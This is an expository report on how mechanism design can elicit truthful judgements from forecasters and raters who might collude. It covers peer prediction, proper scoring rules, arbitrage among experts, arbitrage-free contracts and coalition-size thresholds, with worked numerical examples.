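# Eliciting truthful expert and human judgements when reporters can collude: what mechanism design can guarantee

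## Truthful reporting and the forms collusion takes

Information elicitation is the study of how to ask people for judgements, and how to pay them, so that they answer truthfully. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works out rules under which self-interested people would produce it. Elicitation problems arise when a journal editor wants referees' opinions of a paper, a shopping site wants buyers' opinions of a kettle, a health ministry wants to know how many deaths a policy would prevent, or a firm hires strangers online to label ten thousand images. The requester is the party that asks for the answers, pays for them and acts on them. The people who answer are reporters, called experts when they forecast and raters when they label or compare things.

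*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes underprovision and dishonesty, two problems that arise even when a reporter acts alone. Raters may provide too little feedback because forming an opinion takes work that mostly benefits other people, and they may report dishonestly because they prefer to be nice, fear retaliation or have a stake in the result. A well-chosen payment can partly solve both problems. But many such payments depend on what several people report, so those people can collude by coordinating their answers, either through an explicit pact or because many strangers separately notice that one answer pays best.

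If the requester eventually learns the truth, they can pay each reporter by comparing the report with it, and one reporter's best answer no longer depends on what the others say. A group of forecasters may still find an arbitrage, a joint misreport that never lowers their total pay and sometimes raises it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, advises against comparing reporters with one another whenever the requester can check the truth instead. Often the requester can't, as when only the patient feels a drug's side effects, nobody can observe what a rejected policy would have done, or a forecast can't be checked until everyone involved has died.

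### A plumber and his clients

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, use the example of Alice, who hires a plumber named Bob. Plumbers are either good or bad. Good ones satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones satisfy 15%. Alice and everyone else start with the same estimate, called the prior belief, that Bob is good with probability 0.8. This implies that a client will be satisfied with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

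Bob does a plumbing job for Alice, and she privately observes how it turned out. This observation is her signal. The review site that wants her opinion does not know Bob's type, meaning whether he is a good plumber, and cannot hire him to find out. Alice's signal changes what she believes about Bob, and therefore what she expects other clients to have seen. After good work, she puts the chance that Bob is a good plumber at 96% and the chance that another client was satisfied at 87%. After bad work, these figures are 32% and 39%. Everything that follows depends on the gap between 87% and 39%, because it means that two clients with different experiences would bet differently on whether a third was satisfied.

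A strategy specifies what to report for each signal. With two signals and two possible reports, there are four strategies: report honestly, always say "good", always say "bad", or always report the opposite of the signal. A set of strategies, one per client, is an equilibrium if no client could do better by switching alone. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a reporter does best by telling the truth, under given assumptions about the others. In this example we assume the others are honest, so incentive compatibility means that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

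An equilibrium guarantees only that no client can gain by switching alone. Two clients might still gain by switching together, and there can be other equilibria, some of which may pay better.

### From scoring forecasts to scoring against a peer

Suppose first that the site could check. It asks Alice for the probability $p$ that Bob's next job goes well, and later finds out. A natural idea is to pay her $p$ if the job goes well and $1-p$ if it doesn't, but this goes wrong: if she believes 87%, her expected payment keeps rising with $p$, so she says 100%. A quadratic payment fixes the problem. Pay $1-(1-p)^2$ if the job goes well and $1-p^2$ if it doesn't. If Alice's real belief is $q$, her expected payment works out to

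$$1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on what she says, and it is smallest when $p=q$. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports her actual belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" only if every other forecast has a lower expected payment. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both assume that the forecaster cares about average pay and not about risk.

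Peer prediction uses another reporter's report in place of the missing outcome. In the version of Miller and colleagues, each rater announces only a signal. The requester picks another rater as the reference and uses the shared prior and the announced signal to compute a probability forecast of the reference rater's report. It then scores this forecast against the actual report with a strictly proper rule. If the reference rater is honest, Alice's true signal produces the forecast she believes, and any other signal would commit her to a forecast she thinks is wrong. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium (each rater would lose by departing alone), provided that different signals lead to different beliefs about the reference rater, which they do except by numerical coincidence.

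Paying people a flat prize for agreeing can reward lying, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a buyer likes it with probability 85% if the quality is high and 45% if it is low. A buyer who disliked it still thinks it 54% likely that the next buyer liked it, so if she were paid a flat prize for a match, she would say that she liked it. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying, so telling the truth is slightly better for her. The requester can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to widen the gap.

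All this requires the requester to know the raters' prior and how they update it, and Lehmann thinks those assumptions are unlikely to hold in most real applications.

### Making honesty pay for one client

For the plumber, Jurca and Faltings need only two prizes: $a$ when both clients say "good" and $b$ when both say "bad", with nothing for a mismatch. They want honesty to beat lying by at least 1, whatever the client saw, assuming the other client is honest. That gives one condition for a satisfied client and one for an unhappy client:

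$$0.87a - 0.13b \ge 1, \qquad 0.61b - 0.39a \ge 1.$$

The cheapest prizes, $a = 1.542$ and $b = 2.625$ (reported as 1.54 and 2.62), meet both conditions exactly. A satisfied Alice then expects 0.87 × 1.54 = 1.34 from saying "good" and 0.13 × 2.62 = 0.34 from saying "bad". An unhappy Alice expects 0.61 × 2.62 = 1.60 from "bad" and 0.39 × 1.54 = 0.60 from "good". In both cases, she expects 1 more from telling the truth than from lying. Three clients in four are satisfied, so an honest client earns about 1.41 on average when the others are also honest.

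The rule can also be seen as a choice between two bets on what the other client will say. The bets are equally attractive to someone who thinks the other client is 63% likely to say "good", which is halfway between 39% and 87%. Alice's estimate is one of those two figures, depending on her signal, so she always prefers the bet that corresponds to reporting her signal truthfully.

The prize for agreeing on "bad" has to be larger than the prize for agreeing on "good". A satisfied client is already fairly sure that another client's report will match hers, so a modest prize is enough. An unhappy client suspects that she may have been unlucky, which makes her less sure of a match, so she needs a larger prize to report "bad".

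### The same prizes, with everyone in on it

If both clients report "bad" whatever happens, their reports always match and each collects 2.62, almost twice what they would get by reporting honestly. These reports contain no information about Bob, but a site that took them at face value would cut its estimate of the probability that he is a good plumber from 80% to about 5%.

The plumber numbers give the following averages when all clients use the same strategy.

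| What every client does | Average payment to each | Would one client gain by departing alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1.41 | No |
| Always says "bad" | 2.62 | No |
| Always says "good" | 1.54 | No |
| Reverses the truth | 1.95 | Yes, after bad work |

Both constant strategies pay more than honesty, and both are equilibria, so neither needs enforcement. For example, a client who reports a good job while everyone else says "bad" earns zero. Reversing the truth also pays well on average, but it would need some kind of enforcement, because an unhappy client who is supposed to say "good" expects 0.94 from doing so and 1.02 from saying "bad".

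Choosing different prizes would not solve this problem. Honest clients sometimes disagree and earn nothing, so their average payment is below the larger of the two prizes, while a group that always says the same thing can collect the larger prize every time. More generally, Jurca and Faltings report that with two possible signals and one reference report, every incentive-compatible payment scheme has at least one lying equilibrium that pays more than the truthful one. Comparing each report with several others at once can avoid this in some cases, but it has drawbacks.

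Real people can find an equilibrium that pays better than honesty, even when they are strangers who cannot talk. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with paid players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each of 20 rounds, three players each secretly received a candy from a house of unknown type and told a clown which kind they had got. Agreeing on M&M's paid 1.50 a round, agreeing on gummy bears paid 1.20, and honest play by everyone was worth 0.91. The players could see only a summary of the others' earlier claims. The share of games in which everybody claimed M&M's regardless of their candy rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of games ended in the honest equilibrium. Among players who worked alone for a flat 0.90 a round, two thirds were honest throughout.

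This was probably a somewhat harsh test. Lehmann points out that the players had many rounds to learn to coordinate, and that honesty took no effort, which favours the flat fee. The result might differ for a task that takes real work. Still, it shows that a group can reach a collusive equilibrium without its members talking to each other.

### How coalitions differ

A coalition is a group of reporters who choose their reports jointly, and the harm it can do depends first on its size. A full coalition contains every reporter. A smaller one leaves outsiders, who make lying risky if they are honest. For example, a client who always says "bad" and is paired with an honest reference reporter has an expected payment of only 0.25 × 2.62 = 0.66.

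When clients talk to each other matters almost as much. Clients who talk before Bob does any work can agree only on strategies, but those who talk afterwards can tell each other what they are going to report. Once Alice knows that the other client will say "good", she gets 1.54 for "good" and nothing for "bad", whatever she saw. A deal can also look attractive beforehand and bad later. If clients agree to reverse the truth, they can expect 1.95 on average, against 1.41 for honesty, yet a client who has just had bad work done would get 0.94 under the deal and 1.60 if everyone were honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) finds that truthful reporting withstands collusion by larger groups when members weigh up their gains after seeing their signals rather than before.

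Colluders can all follow the same instruction or take different roles. A shared instruction is easy to spread. Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog that calculates the most profitable lie and posts it for anyone to follow. Assigning roles is harder because someone has to identify the members before telling each one what to do, and colluders may not want to leave evidence of who took part.

Side payments, in which colluders who gain compensate those who lose, can make collusion worthwhile for everyone involved. Suppose three clients know that the site compares Alice's report with Carol's, Carol's with Dan's, and Dan's with Alice's. Dan is honest, but Alice and Carol agree always to say "bad". Alice now matches every time and gains about 1.22 over honest reporting, while Carol, who is compared with Dan, loses about 0.75. Carol should refuse without a transfer, but the pair gains about 0.47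 overall, which they can split so that both benefit. Miller and colleagues had left open whether the gain from knowing a colluding partner's report would outweigh the partner's loss, and with these prizes it does.

Transfers this small are inconvenient to arrange between strangers, and may be impossible when the reward is reputation points. A person who controls several accounts, known as sybils, doesn't need transfers. If Alice runs Carol's account as well as her own, she cares only about their total reward.

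The examples so far assume that colluders want money, but they may instead want less work. A client who never looks at the pipes can say "good" and expect 0.75 × 1.54 = 1.16 when scored against an honest reference. Looking raises this to 1.41, so it isn't worthwhile if the client values the time and trouble at more than 0.25. Miller and colleagues show that the requester can multiply all the payments until looking is worthwhile, but this works only if the other raters look too. They also show how to prevent a coalition of all the raters from making money as a group, by charging each rater the score of some other rater so that the payments sum to zero. The coalition can still gain by skipping the work, because honest raters would do that work for the same total of zero.

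The preference data used to train AI models come from people who read two answers from a model and say which is better. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of feedback among the applications of peer prediction. If raters' pay depends on matching other raters, they can skip the reading and all favour something visible at a glance, such as the longer answer.

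Colluders may also want a particular result. For example, a restaurant owner's friends want a good review to appear, and Bob might pay for one. In the plumber example the margin for honesty is 1, so a bribe of more than 1 is enough to get an unhappy client to report "good". If the requester makes the prizes ten times as large, a bribe below 10 is no longer enough, but each honest report costs about 14, and two clients who agree always to say "bad" collect 26 each.

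## Experts whose forecasts can be checked against outcomes

A requester can score forecasts of tomorrow's rain without using peer reports. They wait a day to see whether it rains, then pay each expert by a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule. Each expert's pay doesn't depend on what the others report, but experts who disagree can still gain by colluding.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, honest reports earn them a total of 2.38 if it rains (0.64, 0.75 and 0.99) and 1.78 if it stays dry (0.84, 0.75 and 0.19). If they all report 60%, the average of their beliefs, they earn a total of 2.52 if it rains and 1.92 if it stays dry, which is 0.14 more in each case.

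Not every member gains directly. For example, the 90% expert loses 0.15 if it rains. But the three can agree beforehand to pool their pay, give each member what their honest forecast would have earned, and split the remaining 0.14, so that everyone comes out ahead whether or not it rains. This is arbitrage as defined earlier.

### Why averaging pays

The quadratic rule starts each expert at 1 and deducts the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Squaring makes large errors disproportionately expensive, so a group saves money by replacing one large error and one small error with two medium ones. For $n$ experts whose forecasts average $\bar p$, the total deduction if it rains is

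$$\sum_i (1-p_i)^2 = n(1-\bar p)^2 + \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the experts disagree, and it is zero if they all report $\bar p$. The same term appears if it stays dry, so the experts gain the same amount by averaging whatever the weather. For the three experts, the term is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. It grows with the square of the disagreement, so two experts at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much by averaging as two experts at 40% and 60%.

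Simon French pointed this out in 1983. The argument works for any score that is strictly concave in the forecast, such as the logarithmic score. Strict concavity means that the score's graph bends downwards under every outcome, so the average of several different forecasts scores higher than the average of their separate scores.

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that for a yes-or-no event the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, concave or not. If the event is rain, choosing a forecast amounts to choosing a bet that pays one amount if it rains and another if it doesn't. The expected value of each bet, plotted against the probability of rain, is a straight line. Under a smooth strictly proper rule, these lines are the tangents to a curve that bends upwards, and an honest expert picks the tangent at his or her own belief.

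If the members of a coalition disagree, the average of the lines they would honestly pick lies strictly below the curve. One of the available tangents has the same slope as this average line, and since it touches the curve, it lies above the average line by a constant amount. If every member picks that tangent, the coalition gains this amount per member whether it rains or not.

The forecast that does this isn't always the plain average. The spherical rule, which is strictly proper but not concave, pays the probability given to the actual outcome divided by the length of the probability vector. Two experts who believe 10% and 40% always gain in total by both saying 27.5%, but they can lose by both saying the average, 25%.

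Chun and Shachter show that honesty among colluding experts about their beliefs can be an equilibrium under the quadratic rule if they report their average, share the gain in proportion to their weights, and each expect the others' average belief to equal their own. The last assumption is strong, though it may suit people who believe in the wisdom of crowds.

Experts can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that collects people's forecasts and promises to pay them exactly what the requester would have paid. The portal then submits the same forecast for everyone and keeps the difference. With our three experts, it would submit 60% three times and make 0.14, and its operator wouldn't need to know anything about the weather.

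### What the requester loses

Collusion also hides information, which may hurt the requester more than the extra pay does. If all three experts say 60%, they appear to agree, and the requester may decide not to consult anyone else. The requester also can't tell which expert was most accurate, and so whom to trust next time. If the requester already trusts the 90% expert twice as much as each of the others, the weighted average of the honest reports would be 67.5%, but the colluding reports give 60%.

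The requester can't easily work backwards to the real beliefs either. Neyman and Roughgarden calculate that the three experts would profit from any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7%, and could also profit from differing false reports. Chun and Shachter identify one case where the requester still gets the information it wanted, though it pays more for it. This happens when the rule is quadratic, the coalition reports its weighted average, and the requester wanted only that average.

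Forecasters often have a good reason to talk to each other. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, had its forecasters discuss questions in small groups before they reported (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020, *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*). Discussion can improve forecasts and produce real consensus, so identical reports aren't proof of collusion, but it also gives forecasters a chance to arrange an arbitrage.

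### Paying experts relative to each other

One fix is to make the total payment constant. With two experts, the requester can pay each one their own score minus the other's, so the payments always sum to zero. Honesty is still strictly best for each expert acting alone, because neither can affect the score subtracted from their own.

Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak's competitive scoring rule extends this to larger groups by paying each expert their own score minus the average score of all the experts. A coalition of all the experts can't gain. But Chun and Shachter prove that any coalition of two or more that leaves someone out can still gain if its members disagree. Its gain is a fraction $1-c/n$ of what it would have been under ordinary scoring, where $c$ is the size of the coalition and $n$ is the number of experts. The money comes from the honest outsiders instead of the requester, which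 gives honest people a reason not to take part. In a large group with similar spreads of opinion, the coalition's total gain is greatest when it includes half of the experts.

Market scoring rules, which economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets, pay each person for improving on the previous person's forecast. They also allow arbitrage, at least when an outsider reports before each colluder and doesn't react to the colluders' reports. Chun and Shachter wrote that whether a strictly proper rule without arbitrage exists was still an open question, but that "it seems unlikely".

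### Keeping forecasts away from certainty

Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper rule without arbitrage for forecasts that stay away from 0 and 1. Let $S$ be the sum of all $n$ forecasts, let $x$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let $k$ be an even number. Expert $i$ receives

$$\left(S-\frac n2\right)^k + k(x-p_i)\left(S-\frac n2\right)^{k-1}.$$

With the other forecasts fixed, this is again a choice among tangents to an upward-bending curve, so each expert acting alone does best by being honest. A coalition's total pay depends only on the sum of its members' forecasts, so they can't gain by moving their forecasts closer together unless the sum changes. If all forecasts lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and $k$ exceeds $(n+2)/(2\epsilon)$, raising the sum increases the coalition's pay if it rains and reduces it if it doesn't. Lowering the sum does the reverse, so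 no joint misreport can increase the coalition's pay in one case without reducing it in the other.

The restriction on forecasts seems mild. Freeman and colleagues point out that the prediction market PredictIt doesn't allow trades below 1 cent or above 99 cents on the dollar. The payments, however, are hardly practical. With five experts and forecasts limited to between 10% and 90%, $k$ must exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues put the largest payments at around $10^{13}$. Accounting for the limits on forecasts lowers this figure, but with $k=36$ and all five experts close to 90%, each would still collect about 190 billion if it rained and owe about a trillion if it didn't.

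Dividing all payments by a huge number keeps the rule strictly proper but leaves most experts with almost no incentive. Five experts whose forecasts average 52% would each receive or owe less than $10^{-33}$ even before the division. The rule is also poor at identifying good forecasters. If the forecasts average above 50% and it rains, the experts who thought rain less likely earn more.

Freeman and colleagues also tried giving up strict properness, for example with a rule that pays 1 to everyone whose forecast was on the right side of 50%. This rule offers two bets. They prove that a single proper scoring rule applied to everyone is free of arbitrage in general only if it offers one or two. With three bets, colluders at the two extremes can sometimes gain by all switching to the middle one, whereas with two, moving more people to the rain bet always loses the coalition money if it stays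 dry. The drawback is that an expert who believes 90% earns the same by saying 51%.

Another option is to pay everyone the score of the median forecast. Colluders can't improve this score under one outcome without worsening it under the other. Honesty is never worse than lying and is sometimes better, because an expert's forecast might turn out to be the median. But everyone earns the same, and in our example the 90% expert could say anything above 50% without affecting anyone's pay.

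A requester can combine the two rules by adding a small share of the median score to the two-bet payment. This distinguishes experts on opposite sides of the threshold and gives everyone some reason to report an exact belief. The share has to be small because a large one can reward collusion. If three experts believe 100%, 100% and 0%, and the requester adds the full quadratic score of the median, truthful reports earn them a total of 5 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. If they all say 50%, they earn more in either case, 5.25 and 2.25. Freeman and colleagues consider the combined rules a practical option, and I think that's reasonable for a requester who mostly needs to know which side of a threshold each expert is on.

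### A strictly proper contract without arbitrage

Neyman and Roughgarden showed that Chun and Shachter's guess was wrong. Their contract works for any forecasts, including 0 and 1, and for any number of outcomes. Take $m$ experts and two outcomes, and let $q_i$ be the probability that expert $i$ gave to whatever actually happened. Write $\bar q_{-i}$ for the average of the other experts' $q$. Expert $i$ receives

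$$s(q_i) - (m-1)^2 s(\bar q_{-i}) + a\,\bar q_{-i}, \qquad s(q)=1-2(1-q)^2,$$

where the constant $a$ is either negative or at least $4(m-1)^2$. The score $s$ is the quadratic rule with its deduction doubled. (The 2.38 and 1.78 in the opening example come from the version without the factor 2.)

An expert acting alone can affect only the first term, which is a strictly proper score, so honesty is strictly best. The other two terms deal with coalitions.

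The proof begins by rewriting the payment. Let $R_i$ be the sum of the other experts' $q$, so that $\bar q_{-i}=R_i/(m-1)$. The factor $(m-1)^2$ cancels the division by $m-1$, which puts the others' forecasts on the same scale as the expert's own. Completing the square then gives

$$2(d-R_i)^2 - 2(1-q_i)^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad d = m-1-\frac{a}{4(m-1)}.$$

This is a difference of two squares, so it factorises. With $Q=R_i+q_i$ for the sum over all experts, it becomes

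$$2(d+1-Q)(d-1-Q+2q_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The first bracket is the same for everyone, and $q_i$ appears on its own only once, without a square. Adding up the payments to a coalition of $c$ experts, whose $q$ sum to $T$, gives

$$2(d+1-Q)\bigl(c(d-1-Q)+2T\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

If the outsiders' $q$ sum to $U$, then $Q=T+U$. The coalition can't change $U$, so its total pay depends only on $T$, and it gains nothing by moving its members' forecasts closer together while keeping the same average.

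The remaining step is to check how the total changes when the coalition changes $T$. For two colluders, the total simplifies to $4(d+1-T-U)(d-1-U)$, which is linear in $T$ with slope $-4(d-1-U)$. If $a$ is negative, $d$ is greater than $m-1$, and the $m-2$ outsiders can contribute at most $m-2$ to $U$, so the slope is always negative. If $a$ is at least $4(m-1)^2$, $d$ is zero or less and the slope is always positive. For larger coalitions, the total is quadratic in $T$, but its minimum is never strictly inside the range of possible values of $T$, so the total again only rises or only falls as $T$ increases.

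Each expert's probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, so a coalition that raises its total probability of rain lowers its total probability of no rain by the same amount. Its pay then rises under one outcome and falls under the other, which rules out arbitrage.

When the experts report 40%, 50% and 90%, the total is $-6.12+1.8a$ if it rains and $-2.52+1.2a$ if it doesn't. The total is the same if they all report 60%. With three experts, $a$ must be negative or at least 16. Here is what each expert earns by reporting honestly under one negative value of $a$ and one value that is at least 16.

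| Forecast of rain | $a=-1$, rain | $a=-1$, dry | $a=16$, rain | $a=16$, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3.70 | 0.30 | 8.20 | 5.40 |
| 50% | −3.17 | −0.47 | 7.88 | 5.48 |
| 90% | −1.05 | −3.55 | 6.60 | 5.80 |
| Together | −7.92 | −3.72 | 22.68 | 16.68 |

With $a=-1$ most of the payments are negative, so the experts would owe the requester money. A flat fee fixes this without affecting anyone's incentives. A fee of 6 each is enough for three experts, but for ten it would have to be 83 each. With ten experts, an expert's own forecast can change his or her pay by at most 2, and most of the variation in pay would come from what other people said.

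With $a=16$ no payment is negative, but the payments rank the experts backwards, because if it rains, the expert who said 90% earns the least. That expert still has no reason to lie, because the extra money the others receive comes from terms they can't influence. To find out who forecasts well, a requester should compute ordinary scores separately instead of using the payments.

Colluders who all report their average forecast, such as 60%, also earn as much in total under the contract as they would by being honest, so even a small outside reason to look unanimous could lead them to collude. The proof assumes that experts care only about their pay, so it doesn't cover those who want to influence the requester's decision.

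### Gambles that every colluder likes

Arbitrage requires a plan that can't lose colluders money, but people who are confident in their forecasts may accept some risk. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore define expected arbitrage as a joint misreport that doesn't lower the coalition's expected total pay by any member's own beliefs, and raises it by at least one member's.

The contract lets experts gain by lying together. Suppose three experts all believe the chance of rain is 50%. If they report this honestly, they earn a total of $-4.5+1.5a$ whether or not it rains. If they all report 100%, they earn a total of $-9+3a$ if it rains and $9$ if it doesn't. Their expected total is then $1.5a$, which is 4.5 more than they earn by reporting honestly.

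Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a starker example, in which all the experts are certain of rain and $a$ is just below zero. With three experts, each expects about −3 for reporting honestly and 3 if they all report that rain is impossible. The joint misreport isn't arbitrage, because honesty would have paid better if it had stayed dry, but none of the experts thinks that could happen. Neyman also proves that whenever expected arbitrage exists, the coalition can share the money so that no member expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. Each member receives what they would have earned if everyone had been honest, plus an equal share of the group's gain or loss.

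Under ordinary quadratic scoring, three experts who all believe 50% each maximise their expected score by reporting 50%, so they gain nothing as a group by lying, and neither does one person with three accounts. Neyman and Roughgarden's contract stops experts who disagree from colluding for a guaranteed profit, but it gives experts who agree, or one person with several accounts, a reason to gamble on a false report. The better rule depends on which kind of coalition the requester expects.

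### Does random pairing solve the problem?

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claimed that two strictly proper mechanisms rule out expected arbitrage because a random element keeps experts from coordinating their lies in advance. Edwards withdrew the paper in November 2024, and the withdrawal notice gives no reason.

A simple design shows that randomness alone isn't enough to prevent collusion. The requester pairs the experts at random and pays each one their own score minus their partner's. Each pair's payments sum to zero, so two colluders who are paired together can't gain anything.

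But two colluders may end up in different pairs, and then averaging their forecasts again raises their total score. The following counterexample was calculated for this report. Suppose four experts are paired at random, and two of them collude. One colluder believes the chance of rain is 40%, and the other believes it is 90%. Each expert's score is $1-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With probability 1/3 the colluders are partners, and their combined earnings are zero whatever they report. With probability 2/3 each faces an outsider, whose score they can't affect. In that case, honest reports give the colluders a total score of 1.63 if it rains and 1.03 if it doesn't. If both report 65%, the totals are 1.755 and 1.155, which is 0.125 more in either case.

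So the colluders never lose, and they gain about 0.083 on average over the draw. Colluders can profit with other numbers too, because the payment under random pairing, averaged over the possible partners, is a constant multiple of the payment under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that a coalition that leaves someone out can exploit that rule.

A fixed ring works for exactly three experts. Ann is paid her score minus Ben's, Ben his score minus Cath's, and Cath hers minus Ann's. The three payments always sum to zero. If Ann and Ben collude, Ben's score cancels out and together they earn Ann's score minus Cath's. Of their two reports, only Ann's affects this total, and Ann expects any change from her true belief to cost them money. The same holds for the other two pairs, so there is no expected arbitrage.

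With four experts in a fixed ring, two who sit opposite each other are each matched with outsiders, so they can profit again by averaging their reports. It appears to be still open whether any strictly proper scoring rule can prevent expected arbitrage with four or more experts.

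## How large a coalition an ordinary agreement payment withstands

When the requester can never check a judgement against an outcome, they have to compare reporters with one another. In the plumber example, a single client who always says "bad" loses money if the others are honest, but if all the clients say "bad", they earn almost twice what they would by being honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* calculates how large a group must be for lying together to become profitable under the peer prediction payments of Miller and colleagues.

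### Two ways to judge a gain

Honest reporting is a $k$-strong equilibrium if no group of up to $k$ reporters can switch to a joint plan that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. When $k$ is 1, this is an ordinary equilibrium.

The paper has two versions of this concept, which differ in when coalition members judge their gains. In an "ex-ante Bayesian *k*-strong equilibrium", members compare their average pay before anyone has seen a signal, so they will accept a plan that loses money after one signal if it gains enough after the other. In a "Bayesian *k*-strong equilibrium", they reject any plan that would lower a member's expected pay after any signal. Members accept fewer plans under this second test, so a coalition generally has to be larger to find one they will accept.

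### The threshold for 100 raters

In the paper's example, 100 raters each privately see a "high" or "low" signal about an item. The chance of seeing "high" is 2/3. A rater who sees "high" thinks each other rater has an 80% chance of having seen "high" too, and a rater who sees "low" puts that chance at 40%. The payment rule is peer prediction with every other rater as a reference, and it pays the average score. It uses the quadratic rule with the deduction doubled, which gives these payments for each comparison:

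| | Other rater says "high" | Other rater says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says "high" | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Rater says "low" | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone is honest, each rater earns 0.627 on average. Now suppose that $k$ raters agree always to say "high". Each comparison with a fellow colluder pays 0.92, which is 0.293 more than honesty. Each comparison with an honest rater pays 0.52 on average, which is 0.107 less. A colluder has $k-1$ fellow colluders and $100-k$ honest peers, and so expects

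$$\frac{0.92\,(k-1)+0.52\,(100-k)}{99}.$$

A colluder earns more than the honest payment of 0.627 if fellow colluders make up more than 0.107/(0.107 + 0.293), or 26.7%, of the other 99 raters. The number of fellow colluders, $k-1$, must therefore exceed 26.4, so the smallest profitable group has 28 members. The paper's text gives 27, but its theorem implies 28, because 27 colluders would each earn only 0.625.

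For a general formula, let $R(a,b)$ be the payment for reporting $a$ when the other rater reports $b$, with $H$ for "high" and $L$ for "low". With $n$ raters, always saying "high" is profitable if

$$k-1 > (n-1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R(L,b)-R(H,b)\mid \text{saw low}\right]}{R(H,H)-R(H,L)}.$$

The numerator is what a rater who saw "low" loses by saying "high" when the other rater is honest, here 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. The denominator is how much more a rater earns for saying "high" when the other rater says "high" than when the other says "low", here 0.92 + 0.28 = 1.2. The ratio is again 26.7%. Swapping "high" and "low" gives the condition for always saying "low", a strategy that requires 81 colluders.

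Subtler strategies, such as lying at random or having only some members lie, don't help a smaller group. The paper shows that members who follow different strategies earn no more on average than if they all followed the average of those strategies, and that the best common strategy is always one of four: reporting honestly, always saying "high", always saying "low" or reversing the truth. A group too small to profit from always giving the same report can't profit from reversing the truth either. In this example, reversing the truth pays only 0.547 even if all 100 raters do it.

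Because the proof limits the group's average pay, side payments can't make collusion profitable for 27 or fewer raters either. Even a group of 28 may have trouble sticking to its plan, because a member who sees "low" expects 0.396 from following the plan and 0.455 from secretly reporting the truth. Following the plan is the better choice only in groups of at least 35, so a smaller group needs trust or some way to punish members who deviate.

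### When members refuse to risk a loss

Under the stricter test, the member who could lose by colluding is again the one who sees "low". Honesty would pay this member 0.52. Saying "high" pays 0.20 on average against an honest rater and 0.92 against a colluder, so the member breaks even if 44 of the other 99 raters are colluding. The smallest group that passes the test therefore has 45 members. Members who see "high" gain in a group of any size, because they report what they saw and the other colluders always match them.

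The tests give different results for a group of 40. Always saying "high" raises each member's average pay from 0.627 to 0.678, but a member who sees "low" expects only 0.484, so cautious members would refuse to take part.

The theorem for cautious groups also requires enough raters. With these numbers, the condition in its proof holds for 107 raters or more. With exactly 100, the theorem doesn't rule out a subtler plan that works for a group of fewer than 45.

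### What moves the threshold

Switching to the logarithmic score barely helps. The smallest profitable group grows from 28 to 29 (the paper's text again gives one fewer), and the smallest group that passes the stricter test grows from 45 to 47.

Scaling up every payment equally doesn't raise the threshold, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. With the plumber's prizes, 39 clients out of 100 could profit by always saying "bad", however much the site scaled up the prizes. Changing the payments relative to each other can raise the threshold, but this has a drawback.

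How much a signal tells a rater about the other raters matters far more. Under the quadratic score, the share of a colluder's peers who must also be colluding is

$$\frac{(p_H-p_L)^2}{2p_H-1},$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the chances that another rater saw "high", as judged by a rater who saw "high" and by one who saw "low". In the example these are 80% and 40%. If the item were harder to judge, so that they were 73% and 53%, the gap would be half as large and the smallest profitable group would fall from 28 to 10. Collusion is therefore easiest on difficult items, where raters' signals say little about what others saw.

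The threshold is a share of the raters with whom a colluder might be compared, so collusion takes more people in a larger pool. With the original beliefs, it would take 268 colluders among 1,000 raters, but only two among three or four. A requester who collects a few reports on each item should therefore draw the raters at random from a large pool, so that two colluders are unlikely to be compared with each other.

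### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems assume that there are only two signals, that all raters start with the same beliefs, and that the requester knows those beliefs. They also assume that everyone outside the coalition is honest. If 20 of the 100 raters already say "high" every time, perhaps because they don't bother to look, a group of 12 others can profit by doing the same. Once 34 raters always say "high", any other rater can gain by joining them, even without a group.

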